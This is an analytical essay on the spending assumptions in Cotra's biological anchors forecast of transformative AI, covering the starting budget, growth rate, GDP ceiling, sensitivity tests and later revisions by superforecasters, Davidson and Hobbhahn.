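# The willingness-to-spend assumption in Cotra's biological anchors model

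## What the assumption says and what it does in the model

Biological anchors is a method of forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra set it out in a 2020 report while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Developers train a modern AI model by feeding it a very large number of examples and adjusting its internal settings, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on expensive chips. Cotra estimated how much arithmetic it would take to train a model capable enough to transform the economy, and then asked in which year some developer would be able and willing to pay for it. The answer depends partly on her assumption about willingness to spend, meaning the most that any developer will pay in a given year for the computation in one training run.

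Cotra defines transformative AI as software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she specified that economic growth would become about ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half. This definition does not specify how the software works inside, which makes its cost hard to estimate. Cotra therefore narrowed the target to a single trained model that would bring about the change if people ran many copies of it. She uses the year in which training such a model becomes affordable as a proxy for the year in which transformative AI arrives.

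Open Philanthropy wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive to help it decide what to fund. A decent chance of transformative AI within 10 or 20 years would justify spending more on AI risk and betting on particular companies and techniques, whereas a date 40 years away would favor slow investments such as education. Cotra released the report as a draft in September 2020. Her accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that many of the inputs were not yet settled and that the conclusions were not her employer's institutional view. Even so, *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 visual guide by the research group Epoch AI, judged that the report had probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers' beliefs about timelines.

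### The compute requirement

Cotra counts training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The compute requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model, and she first estimated it for 2020 algorithms.

Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six hypotheses, or "anchors", from biology. The lifetime anchor equates the requirement with the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward because engineered systems tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. Epoch AI gives its median as about 10²⁸ FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Three neural network anchors lie between these two. Each assumes a model that does roughly as much computation per second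 as a brain, and extrapolates from existing models how much training it would need. They differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well: up to about 15 minutes for the short-horizon anchor (10³² FLOP), several days for the medium (3 × 10³⁴) and three decades for the long (10³⁷). The genome anchor also assumes the brain's processing speed, but limits the model to as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, and requires about 10³³ FLOP.

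Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural network anchors together, 10% each on genome and evolution, and 5% on lifetime. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The blended estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude and accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty in the final forecast. The model's public spreadsheet may show equal weights on the six anchors instead. Those are default settings, not her best guess, although she told Filan that equal weights gave a similar median and mainly changed the probabilities for the first five or ten years.

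### The affordability test

The rest of the model is a comparison, repeated for every year. Write S for the dollars a developer will spend on the run in year t, F for the FLOP that a dollar buys, R for the compute requirement with 2020 algorithms, and A for the factor by which algorithmic progress has since cut that requirement. Training a transformative model is affordable in year t when

S(t) × F(t) ≥ R ÷ A(t)

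The left side is the computation that money can buy, which rises as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. The right side falls as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Because R is a probability distribution, the output for each year is also a probability, equal to the share of the distribution that lies below S × F × A in that year. The model uses a single path for spending, with no range around it, so any error in that path directly changes the probability for every year it affects.

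These are the values in the public spreadsheet for the period from 2025 to 2100:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting level: cost of the most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion, in 2020 dollars |
| Growth rate: initial doubling time of that cost | 2 years |
| Ceiling: limit on spending for one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Growth of that GDP, after inflation | 3% a year |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
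| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years |

Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years, depending on the anchor. The projection starts in 2025 because she expected spending to rise very fast until then and more slowly afterward.

Sources give different doubling times for spending. The text of Cotra's 2020 report says "about two years" for the period from 2025 to 2040. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's numbers with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament, lists 2.5 years, and Cotra used the same figure in the interview with Filan. Two years is the better figure for the assumption as she first argued for it, but some of her later remarks about dates are based on 2.5 years.

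As a worked example, $1 billion in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times too little even for the median of the lifetime anchor. Doubling every two years raises the budget to $32 billion by 2035, while hardware becomes 16 times cheaper, so the largest run that year reaches about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the requirement has also halved every two and a half years since 2025, that run is equivalent to one 16 times larger, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms. The short-horizon median is still about thirty times higher. If the same trends continue, with spending held at the ceiling once it gets there, the largest run reaches the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in the second half of the 2040s. It takes a little longer in Cotra's version, whose curves flatten as they approach their limits.

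Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described the test without symbols in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 summary for general readers. In his account, the forecast date is when the amount AI labs can spend equals the cost of training. He put the cost at the time at roughly a million trillion dollars for a model ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks that take days or months of thought. That is far more than the wealth of the world, and a budget of $1 trillion would cover a millionth of it. Bigger budgets can bring the date forward, but on the harder anchors cheaper chips and better algorithms have to close most of the gap.

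### What the spending figure covers

The dollar figure covers only the computation for the final training run, the one that produces the finished model. It excludes the project's other costs, such as salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments. Cotra guessed that for a large project the total cost might fall to between two and ten times the cost of the final run's computation. If a developer trains two large models, abandons them and releases a third, only the computation for training the third counts.

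The figure also excludes the purchase of a data center. Cotra derived her estimate of FLOP per dollar from the price of renting a chip, about $1 an hour for the Nvidia V100, so the cost of a run covers hardware only for the hours it uses. A cluster that costs $10 billion to build may host many training runs and run models for users the rest of the time, but willingness to spend counts only the hours of a single run. The technology industry's yearly investment in data centers, whatever its share of GDP, is therefore a different quantity from the one Cotra capped at 1% of GDP.

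Cotra's forecasts are for the first time anyone completes a training run of a given size, whether or not the model is made public. She expected a considerable delay between completion and publication. A tally of published models could therefore miss the first run of a given size, and an apparent shortfall against her forecasts might partly reflect secrecy.

The word "willingness" is also somewhat vague, as Cotra acknowledged. She told Filan that she meant the sum developers would pay if they believed they had a good chance, but no certainty, of getting some extraordinary system. Observed budgets do not measure that directly. A company that spends $300 million on a run in an ordinary year might have paid several times as much for a better prospect, so the largest known bill is only a lower bound on willingness to spend. The problem shrinks as developers come to believe that they are building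 transformative systems, because their actual spending should then be close to the most they would spend.

The ceiling of 1% of GDP is a level that spending on a training run approaches over decades, not a prediction that somebody will soon spend that much. The American economy, the largest in 2020, produced a little over $20 trillion that year, so 1% was more than $200 billion, or about two hundred times the starting level. A budget that began at $1 billion in 2025 and doubled every two years would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s, or in the later 2040s if it doubled every two and a half years. In the model, the doubling time also lengthens as spending gets closer to the ceiling. In the interview, Cotra estimated that her curve reached it around 2050, with spending approaching $1 trillion. After that, spending grows only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. The model uses GDP only as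 a measure of size and does not specify whether a company or a government pays.

### The dates the model gives

Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's own weights and inputs, the probability that the computation for a transformative model will be affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year in Cotra's model is 2052.

Cotra's stated median for transformative AI was 2050. Epoch AI explains that she rounded the model's median to avoid signaling too much precision, but the model's median also refers to something different, the date when the necessary computation becomes affordable. Affordable computation is not enough if developers lack the data or training environments to use it, and it may not be necessary if a collection of specialized systems can transform the economy before any single model could. Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chances of transformative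 AI in the near term, when unforeseen bottlenecks would matter most, and understated them for later decades, when researchers would have had time to find cheaper ways to build it. She treated the two corrections as canceling out near the median.

Cotra also ran the model with conservative and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the median year for transformative AI as 2090 on the conservative settings and 2040 on the aggressive ones. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 ranges from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. Several inputs changed at once, so these ranges do not isolate the effect of spending.

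Two years later, Cotra moved her overall median from 2050 to 2040. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her earlier probability of transformative AI by 2036 as roughly 15% and raised it to about 35%. Her most important reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. She had come to think that a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, since it could speed up the development of everything else, and that such a model might need only short-horizon training. Both changes lower the compute requirement.

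In a smaller revision, Cotra raised her estimates of FLOP per dollar. She had underestimated the 2020 figure almost tenfold because of newer chips, discounts for large companies and better use of the hardware, and her figure for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Because the model multiplies price-performance by spending, this has the same effect in 2025 as raising the budget for the largest run from $1 billion to nearly $10 billion. Cotra did not change the spending input, although after technology shares fell in 2022 she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than she had when she wrote the report.

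## Why $1 billion, two years and 1% of GDP

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) bases each of the three spending numbers on different evidence. The starting level assumes that training budgets would keep growing at their pace around 2020. The growth rate comes from an estimate of how much a large technology company could raise by 2040, and the ceiling comes from what the United States spent on the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. In 2022 Cotra described her projections for spending, hardware and algorithms as simple trendlines that she had not thought about very much.

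### $1 billion in 2025

Cotra's reference point was AlphaStar, an AI system that DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million at the prices she assumed. She guessed that some company had already spent $2 million to $8 million training an unreleased model two to eight times larger, perhaps to power Google Translate or Google Assistant.

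Cotra wrote that spending on the most expensive run would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. This is correct if the starting point is AlphaStar, since ten doublings in five years turn $1 million into just over $1 billion. If the starting point is her guess about unreleased models, spending would have to double only every seven to nine months.

Cotra thought this pace matched recent experience. Hadshar notes that an influential 2018 OpenAI analysis put the doubling time for the largest runs at 3.6 months, and that later work with more data estimated about six months. Cotra also thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. If budgets kept quadrupling every year, they would pass $1 billion before the end of 2023, so her figure for 2025 allowed for some slowdown.

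Her other argument was that companies such as Google could afford it. She wrote that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" based on promising research and very modest commercial value. That supports a number closer to her conservative estimate for 2025, $300 million. Reaching $1 billion depends on the trend continuing, or on AI products earning substantial revenue by then.

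*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, called the $1 billion figure almost absurd because the whole of OpenAI had started with that much. But Cotra had richer spenders in mind, and $1 billion was less than 1% of the cash held by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament had more specific doubts, which Hadshar also collects. Some pointed out that the cost of the largest runs seemed stuck at around $10 million. They estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million, whereas the older trend implied an experiment costing at least $200 million by 2021. Others expected a shortage of text. DeepMind had recently found that developers were training language models on too little text for their size, and one team concluded that there was not enough text to properly train models above roughly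 100 billion parameters. Forecasters also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and suggested that better algorithms and cheaper chips would reduce the need for bigger budgets. One thought the recent spending might have been motivated by status.

The strongest of these arguments was that costs had stayed flat. If the largest run in 2022 cost about $10 million, spending was already behind Cotra's path by a factor of eight or more. The data argument was weaker. DeepMind's result implied that a developer with a fixed budget should train a smaller model on more text, not that it should spend less. The budget would shrink only if the text ran out, and one forecaster observed that other kinds of data, such as video, could still expand. On the cuts, Cotra herself gave a little weight to the 2022 market downturn, and she was surprised that companies had not done more to sell language models.

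OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament closed. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run to date had already passed the forecasters' median for 2024, although it was less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025. The forecasters had also said little about unreleased models, whose training runs Cotra expected to be the most expensive.

### Doubling every two years

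Spending on the largest training run could not keep doubling every six months for long after 2025, because another five years at that pace would raise it from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Cotra therefore stopped extrapolating the trend. She imagined a company that had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance of training a transformative model, estimated how much it could spend by 2040, and worked backward to a growth rate.

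Cotra began with the cash held by large technology companies. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few executives at any of these companies could have committed tens of billions to a project that was lucrative enough. Apple, which also had over $100 billion, might have moved into AI within five to ten years.

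Cotra then added the money a company could borrow. Large technology companies tended to have a market value about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She doubted that lenders would advance much more than a company's value for one risky venture, but she thought 10% to 50% of that value was possible, or $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to become a larger part of the economy if AI kept improving. She guessed that by about 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.

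Cotra put the final run at about $100 billion because the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as that run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 doublings, each lasting 15 ÷ 6.64 = 2.26 years, which she rounded to "about two years". Rounding down raises the projection somewhat. A budget that doubles every two years reaches $181 billion in 2040, while one that doubles every two and a half years reaches only $64 billion. The slowdown near the ceiling offsets part of the increase from rounding.

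Her ranges for cash, borrowing and total cost allow widely different growth rates. The table below combines the values least favorable to a large run, and then the most favorable. Both combinations use the 2019 figures and do not account for the companies' growth.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Borrowing | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Total available for the project | $150 billion | $600 billion |
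| Project cost as a multiple of the final run | 10 | 2 |
| Final run in 2040 | $15 billion | $300 billion |
| Doubling time from $1 billion in 2025 | 3.8 years | 1.8 years |

Cotra's $100 billion is in the upper part of this range, but the growth she expected in the companies' value would raise both ends. That growth came earlier than she expected. By the end of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple were each worth more than $2 trillion, so the same percentages would have let each of them borrow more than $200 billion at the low end and more than $1 trillion at the high end.

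The argument is weak on timing. It shows that companies could afford a $100 billion training run by 2040, but not why they would take until then to want one. Most of the cash and borrowing power in the calculation already existed in 2019, but companies lacked a reason to risk it on one model. If they became convinced by 2030 and spent $100 billion on a run that year, spending would have to double every nine months to reach that level.

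Some later projections reached such sums much sooner. Fortune (2024) reported an Epoch AI extrapolation in which the largest run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data", and extending a trend does not show who would pay. OpenAI's plans are better evidence of who might. The company had no cash reserve like Microsoft's, yet according to Fortune (2025) it told investors that its spending through 2029 might rise to $115 billion, about $80 billion more than previously expected. That total covers everything OpenAI does, including running models for its users. If all of it went into a single training project, Cotra's ratio would leave $12 billion to $58 billion for the final run, compared with $4 billion on her curve for 2029. The real share for one run would be much smaller, but the plan shows that a company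 can raise money on this scale from investors long before 2040.

Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly later. In a 2022 discussion, she said that budgets could rise quickly because they were still low, but that further increases would be harder once developers were spending tens of billions of dollars on training. She also said that the boom was unsustainable unless it produced transformative AI. Several tournament forecasters also argued that the recent growth could not last many more years. Their objection applies more to the six-month doubling before 2025 than to the two-year doubling after it.

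Two of their other arguments do apply to the later period. One was that companies might reach diminishing returns, so that falling hardware prices would provide most of the growth in model size they wanted. The other was that developers might move to modular systems and train many components separately. Total spending on AI could then rise steeply while each run stayed small. In Cotra's terms, the project would cost far more than ten times its largest run, and her estimate of $100 billion for a single run would be too high even if the company had all the money she expected.

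### 1% of the largest economy's GDP

To set a ceiling on spending for a single training run, Cotra looked at the cost of two large technological projects. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years. The Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon, cost about 3.6% of a year's GDP over its four peak years. She set the ceiling at 1% of GDP.

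One percent of GDP is less than the total spent on either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but those totals cover several years. The Manhattan Project averaged about 0.34% of GDP a year and Apollo about 0.9%. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, equal to about $122 billion in 2025, and NASA's peak during Apollo at around 0.8%, or $244 billion. A developer that spent 1% of GDP on a training run lasting less than a year would therefore spend faster than either project did at its peak.

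The comparison makes the 1% ceiling even harder to justify once the rest of the project is included. If the final run accounts for between a tenth and a half of total spending, as Cotra assumed, an AI project as large as the Manhattan Project would spend 0.17% to 0.85% of GDP on its final run. One as large as Apollo would spend 0.36% to 1.8%. Her 1% is above the first range and near the middle of the second. Spending 1% on the final run implies a whole project costing 2% to 10% of GDP, more than the Manhattan Project and possibly more than Apollo.

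A run's length also limits its cost. Some tournament forecasters thought it unwise to run an experiment for more than a few months. If runs stay that short, their cost depends on how many chips a developer can use at once. Berg and Ho considered a government project that invested $244 billion a year for three years and then used its chips for a 100-day run. The investment comes to $732 billion, but if the equipment lasts four years, the run uses only about 7% of its life, worth roughly $50 billion. Cotra counted the cost of a run by the hour, so even this Apollo-sized program's run would cost less than 0.2% of GDP, before electricity and a cloud provider's profit.

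Both precedents were also public projects that didn't have to pay for themselves. A government can raise taxes for a bomb or a Moon landing, whereas a company has to persuade investors that they will get their money back. But a company that trained a transformative model could expect enormous revenue from it. A country could also afford more than either project cost. Some tournament forecasters who expected higher spending imagined an international project like the Large Hadron Collider, or a race between the United States and China.

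One objection is that 1% of GDP is too low because a single company could nearly reach it. A commenter in an online discussion of the model put 1% of American GDP at $230 billion and Google's 2021 revenue at $281 billion. Alphabet's revenue was about $258 billion that year and $283 billion in 2022, so the comparison roughly holds. But most revenue goes to running the business. Alphabet's 2021 profit was $76 billion, so spending $230 billion would have taken about three years of profit at that rate.

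The same commenter argued that a government could get far more for its money by making chip companies sell close to cost. Nvidia was charging about $33,000 for an H100, its leading AI chip, and the commenter guessed that it could break even at $1,500, which would multiply the computation per dollar by 22. The guess was probably too low, since an H100 needs expensive memory and packaging that a gaming chip of similar size does not. In Cotra's model, cheaper chips would also raise the FLOP per dollar rather than the ceiling on spending. And a lower price would not make more chips available, at least until manufacturers expanded.

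In comments on her draft, Cotra told a reader that she had considered basing the ceiling on world GDP, but whenever she did, she wanted to lower the percentage. She wrote that companies were becoming more global, but that coordination across the whole world would probably still be weaker than within something the size of a nation. She settled on national GDP because it offered more reference points, and said she felt "pretty uncertain" about the choice. World GDP is about four times American GDP, so a quarter of 1% of world GDP would have given almost the same ceiling.

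Cotra also suggested deriving the limit without historical precedents. One could estimate the economic surplus from a transformative model, the share the company would capture and the size of the leading company over time, then calculate how much a rational company would invest. She did not do this calculation, but her definition of transformative AI allows a rough version. If a $100 trillion world economy began to double every two and a half years, it would grow by about 32% in the first year instead of 3%, producing roughly $29 trillion in extra output. A company that captured 1% of that would receive $290 billion in one year, more than the 2020 ceiling of just over $200 billion. If the project had a 50% chance of success, the expected return would be $145 billion from the first year, plus the returns from later years.

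By this reasoning, the possible profit would justify spending more than 1% of GDP, as long as investors believed in it. The reader thought companies might spend even more, "irrationally", treating AI as exploration or philanthropy. Cotra agreed that spending might differ from the rational level but thought it more likely to fall short, because transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies might be unable to raise as much money as the opportunity justified.

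Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, rebuilt Cotra's model with a higher ceiling on spending. Davidson thought that AI systems short of full human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP, while investment in AI was only tens of billions. Davidson assumed that companies and governments would "wake up" to this difference when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending would then climb quickly. In the model, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches about a tenth. Total spending on chips doubles every three years, a rate Davidson based on chip industry revenue, the time needed to build factories and the growth of munitions production in wartime.

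Cotra's curve slows to 3% growth after about $200 billion. Davidson's keeps doubling every three years until a run costs about 1% of world GDP, or $1 trillion, which takes roughly seven more years. If that run still used a tenth of the world's chips, total spending on AI computation would be about $10 trillion a year. The limit would rise further as AI sped up economic growth, whereas Cotra held GDP growth at 3%. One tournament forecaster similarly argued that an AI-driven economic explosion could make almost any budget possible.

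Davidson estimated that the faster growth in spending brings human-level AI forward by about two years, compared with about six years from AI's contribution to research and economic growth. The higher ceiling contributes little, because human-level AI usually arrives in the simulations before any training run gets that expensive. Davidson lists as a limitation that the model does not derive investment from the incentives of companies or governments. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten, describes both Cotra and Davidson as "pretty close on willingness to spend", despite their different ceilings.

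## How much the spending numbers move the forecast date

Replacing Cotra's spending ceiling with Davidson's, which is 1% of world GDP and about four times as high, would move her forecast dates by less than three years. By the time spending reaches either ceiling, cheaper chips and better algorithms double the value of a dollar about every 16 months, so quadrupling spending has the same effect as waiting about 32 months. The starting level and growth rate of spending also matter less than they seem to, unless growth is very slow.

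### A worked example

On Cotra's numbers, the largest run in 2025 is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040 the budget has doubled 7.5 times and a dollar buys 64 times as much computation, so the largest run is about 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Better algorithms reduce the compute required. In Hadshar's list, Cotra's halving times for this requirement range from 2 to 3.5 years, which gives between 4.3 and 7.5 halvings by 2040. That run is then equivalent to one of between 9 × 10³¹ and 8 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The low figure is just below the short-horizon median of 10³², and the medium-horizon median is 36 times the high figure.

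Spending reaches its ceiling of 1% of American GDP, roughly $400 billion, in 2042. After that, it can grow only 3% a year. If the compute requirement halves every three years, effective computation (the size of the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms) doubles about every 10 months before 2042 and every 15 or 16 months afterward. Rising budgets account for 40% of that growth before the ceiling and about 5% after it.

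The example simplifies by having spending growth slow abruptly in 2042, while Cotra's own curve slows before it reaches the limit. If the slowdown follows a logistic curve, the S-shape she used for hardware and algorithms, spending in 2042 would be half the ceiling. Improvements in hardware and algorithms make up for that factor of two in little more than a year, so the example's dates are at most about that much too early.

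It is also unclear when a curve that flattens gradually has reached its ceiling. Talking to Filan, Cotra estimated that spending would get there around 2035 with a one-year doubling time, 2050 with 2.5 years and 2070 with three. With a sharp ceiling, the dates would be 2033, 2047 and 2052. The two dates for a three-year doubling time are so far apart that she was probably not reading the same point on each curve. She also described the ceiling as about $800 billion, rising past $1 trillion, but with 3% growth it would be about $510 billion in 2050 and would not reach $800 billion until the mid-2060s.

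Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a single training run would cost more than $233 billion, or 1% of American GDP in 2021. The costs of 124 published systems had roughly tripled every year. Extending that trend from the most expensive system in the data, which cost $3.27 million, gave 2032, with a 90% interval from 2031 to 2036. The paper's best guess was later, 2040, because the largest systems' costs had grown more slowly and the overall pace looked unsustainable. That estimate had an interval from 2033 to 2062 and assumed a cost of $380 million in 2025, doubling every 18 months. Cotra's path starts higher and grows more slowly, but it also passes $233 billion in 2040.

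### Changing one number at a time

The table shows when the largest training run would meet the median requirement of each neural network anchor, assuming a sharp ceiling and a requirement that halves every three years. Each row below the first changes one spending number.

| Spending input | Ceiling reached | Short horizon | Medium horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's numbers | 2042 | 2039 | 2048 | 2059 |
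| Start at $300 million | 2046 | 2040 | 2048 | 2059 |
| Start at $10 billion | 2035 | 2037 | 2048 | 2059 |
| Growth of 2.4 times a year | 2031 | 2037 | 2048 | 2059 |
| Doubling every 8.4 years | After 2100 | 2046 | 2055 | 2065 |
| Ceiling of 3% of GDP | 2045 | 2039 | 2046 | 2057 |
| Ceiling of 10% of GDP | 2049 | 2039 | 2046 | 2055 |

The medium-horizon column is the best guide to the model's median of 2052, though the two differ because the model combines all six anchors and the uncertainty within each. But Cotra told Filan that when she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted them equally, the probability for the next 30 years was similar to her own.

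Raising the starting level of spending brings forward only the early forecast dates. A developer that starts at $10 billion reaches the spending ceiling seven years sooner than one that starts at $1 billion, but from 2042 onward both can spend the same amount. Cotra's later correction to hardware prices also multiplied the computation available in 2025 by almost ten, but its effect lasts because cheaper hardware still buys more computation after spending reaches the ceiling. The correction would bring the medium-horizon date forward by about four years.

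In the interview, Cotra tried a starting spending level of $100 billion, a hundred times her own figure, and the chance of transformative AI within five years rose from 3% to 10%. That is a big change for so early a date, but small for a hundredfold increase in spending. In 2025, $100 billion would have bought 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is enough for the median of the lifetime anchor, which has only 5% of the weight, but the median of the short-horizon anchor is 2,500 times higher.

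Faster growth has a similar effect. If spending grows 2.4 times a year, close to what later measurements of training costs found, it reaches the ceiling 11 years earlier than on Cotra's path. The date moves most for a requirement of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which becomes affordable in 2031 instead of 2035. It moves by a year and a half at the short-horizon median and not at all at the medium-horizon median, where both budgets are at the ceiling. If spending followed a smooth curve, the medium-horizon date would still move by a few months, or by about a year if the starting assumption were a 2.5-year doubling time. When Cotra shortened the doubling time from 2.5 years to one year, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%, a change she called "not that huge". Removing algorithmic progress cut the same figure to 12%.

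Slower growth moves the dates more than faster growth does. If spending doubles every 8.4 years, it does not reach the ceiling this century, and all three dates move six or seven years later. The ceiling limits how far faster growth can bring the dates forward, but nothing similar limits the delay from slower growth. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore adds more to the chance of a late date than to the chance of an early one, at least for models as expensive as the medium-horizon anchor implies.

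The ceiling affects only forecast dates that fall after spending reaches it. Once spending has reached both the old limit and the new one, multiplying the ceiling by k brings a date forward by about log₂ k ÷ 0.78 years, because effective computation then doubles 0.78 times a year. Tripling the ceiling brings the date forward by two years. Cutting it to 0.2% of GDP, roughly what the Apollo-sized program in Berg and Ho's calculation could spend on a run, delays the date by three years. By the same formula, raising it to 10% would bring the date forward by more than four years, but the medium-horizon date moves by only two because spending has not yet reached the new limit. With no ceiling, the long-horizon date moves from 2059 to 2053, by which time one training run would cost $16 trillion.

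Filan similarly pointed out to Cotra that spending cannot rise more than a hundredfold above 1% of GDP, and that a factor of a hundred is small compared with the range of possible compute requirements. Cotra replied that the speed of the increase still affects the chance of an early date. She found that the rate of progress also mattered more than the eventual limit for hardware and algorithms, because she had set those limits to take effect only after 2060.

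Between 2030 and 2050, effective computation in the example doubles about 21 times, while the probability in Cotra's model rises from 8% to 46%. By this rough conversion, each doubling of the budget adds about two percentage points, and tripling the ceiling would add about three points to the probability by 2050.

### The superforecasters' numbers

The most thorough test of different inputs used forecasts from the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each of the three questions that matched inputs in Cotra's model was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters. The institute's researchers and Hadshar put the median answers into her spreadsheet and left the compute requirement, the anchor weights and the 1% ceiling unchanged.

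| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 to 11.2 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 to 7.5 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 to 3.4 years |
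| Probability by 2030 | 8% | 3% | 1% to 6% |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 7% to 32% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 31% to 71% |
| Median year | 2052 | About 2090 | About 2065 to after 2100 |

The ranges for the results come from setting every input to its most aggressive or most conservative value at once. Even the most aggressive combination gave a lower probability by 2050 than Cotra's best guess. The median answers from the tournament's experts, most of whom did not specialize in AI, produced similar results, but their most aggressive inputs gave a 51% probability by 2050, the only result above Cotra's figure.

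Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending explained more of the difference than any other input, followed by how fast computation gets cheaper. The researchers inferred the 8.4-year doubling time from forecasts for 2024 and 2050. At that rate, the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million, and Cotra's ceiling for that year is more than 1,500 times higher. The 2050 budget would be $8 billion with her starting level and the superforecasters' growth rate, and $36 billion with their starting level and her 2.5-year doubling time, so the slow growth reduces the budget more than the low start does.

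The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, but this could not make up for the smaller budgets. The spreadsheet in the test limits the total gain from algorithms to a factor of 100 on the short-horizon anchor and 1,000 on the medium-horizon one. Halving the compute requirement every 1.6 years would reach those limits by about 2035 and 2041, respectively. The limits probably also explain why the results hardly changed when the researchers slowed algorithmic progress to one halving every 2.7 years.

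Cotra reviewed the comparison and agreed that it could use a doubling time of 2.5 years for her forecast, instead of the two years in her spreadsheet. In the worked example, the longer doubling time delays the short-horizon date by just over a year and leaves the medium-horizon date unchanged.

The median of 2090 comes from Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs and was not their own prediction. They were not asked for a compute requirement, and they probably would not have accepted the model. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world GDP grew more than 15%. Some of the questions also differed from Cotra's inputs: the one on algorithms concerned a single image-classification test, and the one on hardware asked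 for retail prices, without the discounts that large companies get.

### A revision that did not rely on spending

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher at Apollo Research, revised Cotra's inputs in 2022 and brought the model's median forward from about 2052 to 2036. That is a much larger shift than any of the increases in spending could produce. His table of inputs has no row for spending, and none of the disagreements he listed concerned it.

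One of Hobbhahn's main changes was to assume faster algorithmic progress, with the compute requirement halving every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Without any limit on the total gain, that would reduce the requirement by a factor of roughly 120 to 350 between 2025 and 2036, compared with 9 to 45 at Cotra's rates. He thought her estimate missed both improvements in the software that runs AI chips and the help that AI systems would give to researchers.

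Hobbhahn also assumed a smaller model. His median model does about a third as much computation per second as the human brain, while Cotra's does ten times as much. Cotra had told Filan that the amount of training data a model needs grows roughly in proportion to its size. On the neural network anchors, a model 30 times smaller therefore needs about a thousand times less computation to train. Once spending reached its ceiling of 1% of GDP, raising it could not have the same effect, because a thousandfold increase would bring it to ten times the whole economy.

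Finally, Hobbhahn changed the anchor weights. He cut evolution from 10% to 3% and genome from 10% to 1%, and divided the difference among the lifetime and neural network anchors. His only change that made the forecast later was to slow hardware progress from a doubling every 2.5 years to one every 2.8. Together, the changes moved the date by which the model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI from about 2032 to 2025, and the date for a 75% chance from about 2085 to 2052. Astral Codex Ten later agreed that algorithmic progress, not spending, was the main reason Cotra's date was too late.

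Hobbhahn's more aggressive version had a median of 2032. In December 2023 he wrote that even this was too conservative, and that he had probably been wrong to expect slower hardware progress.

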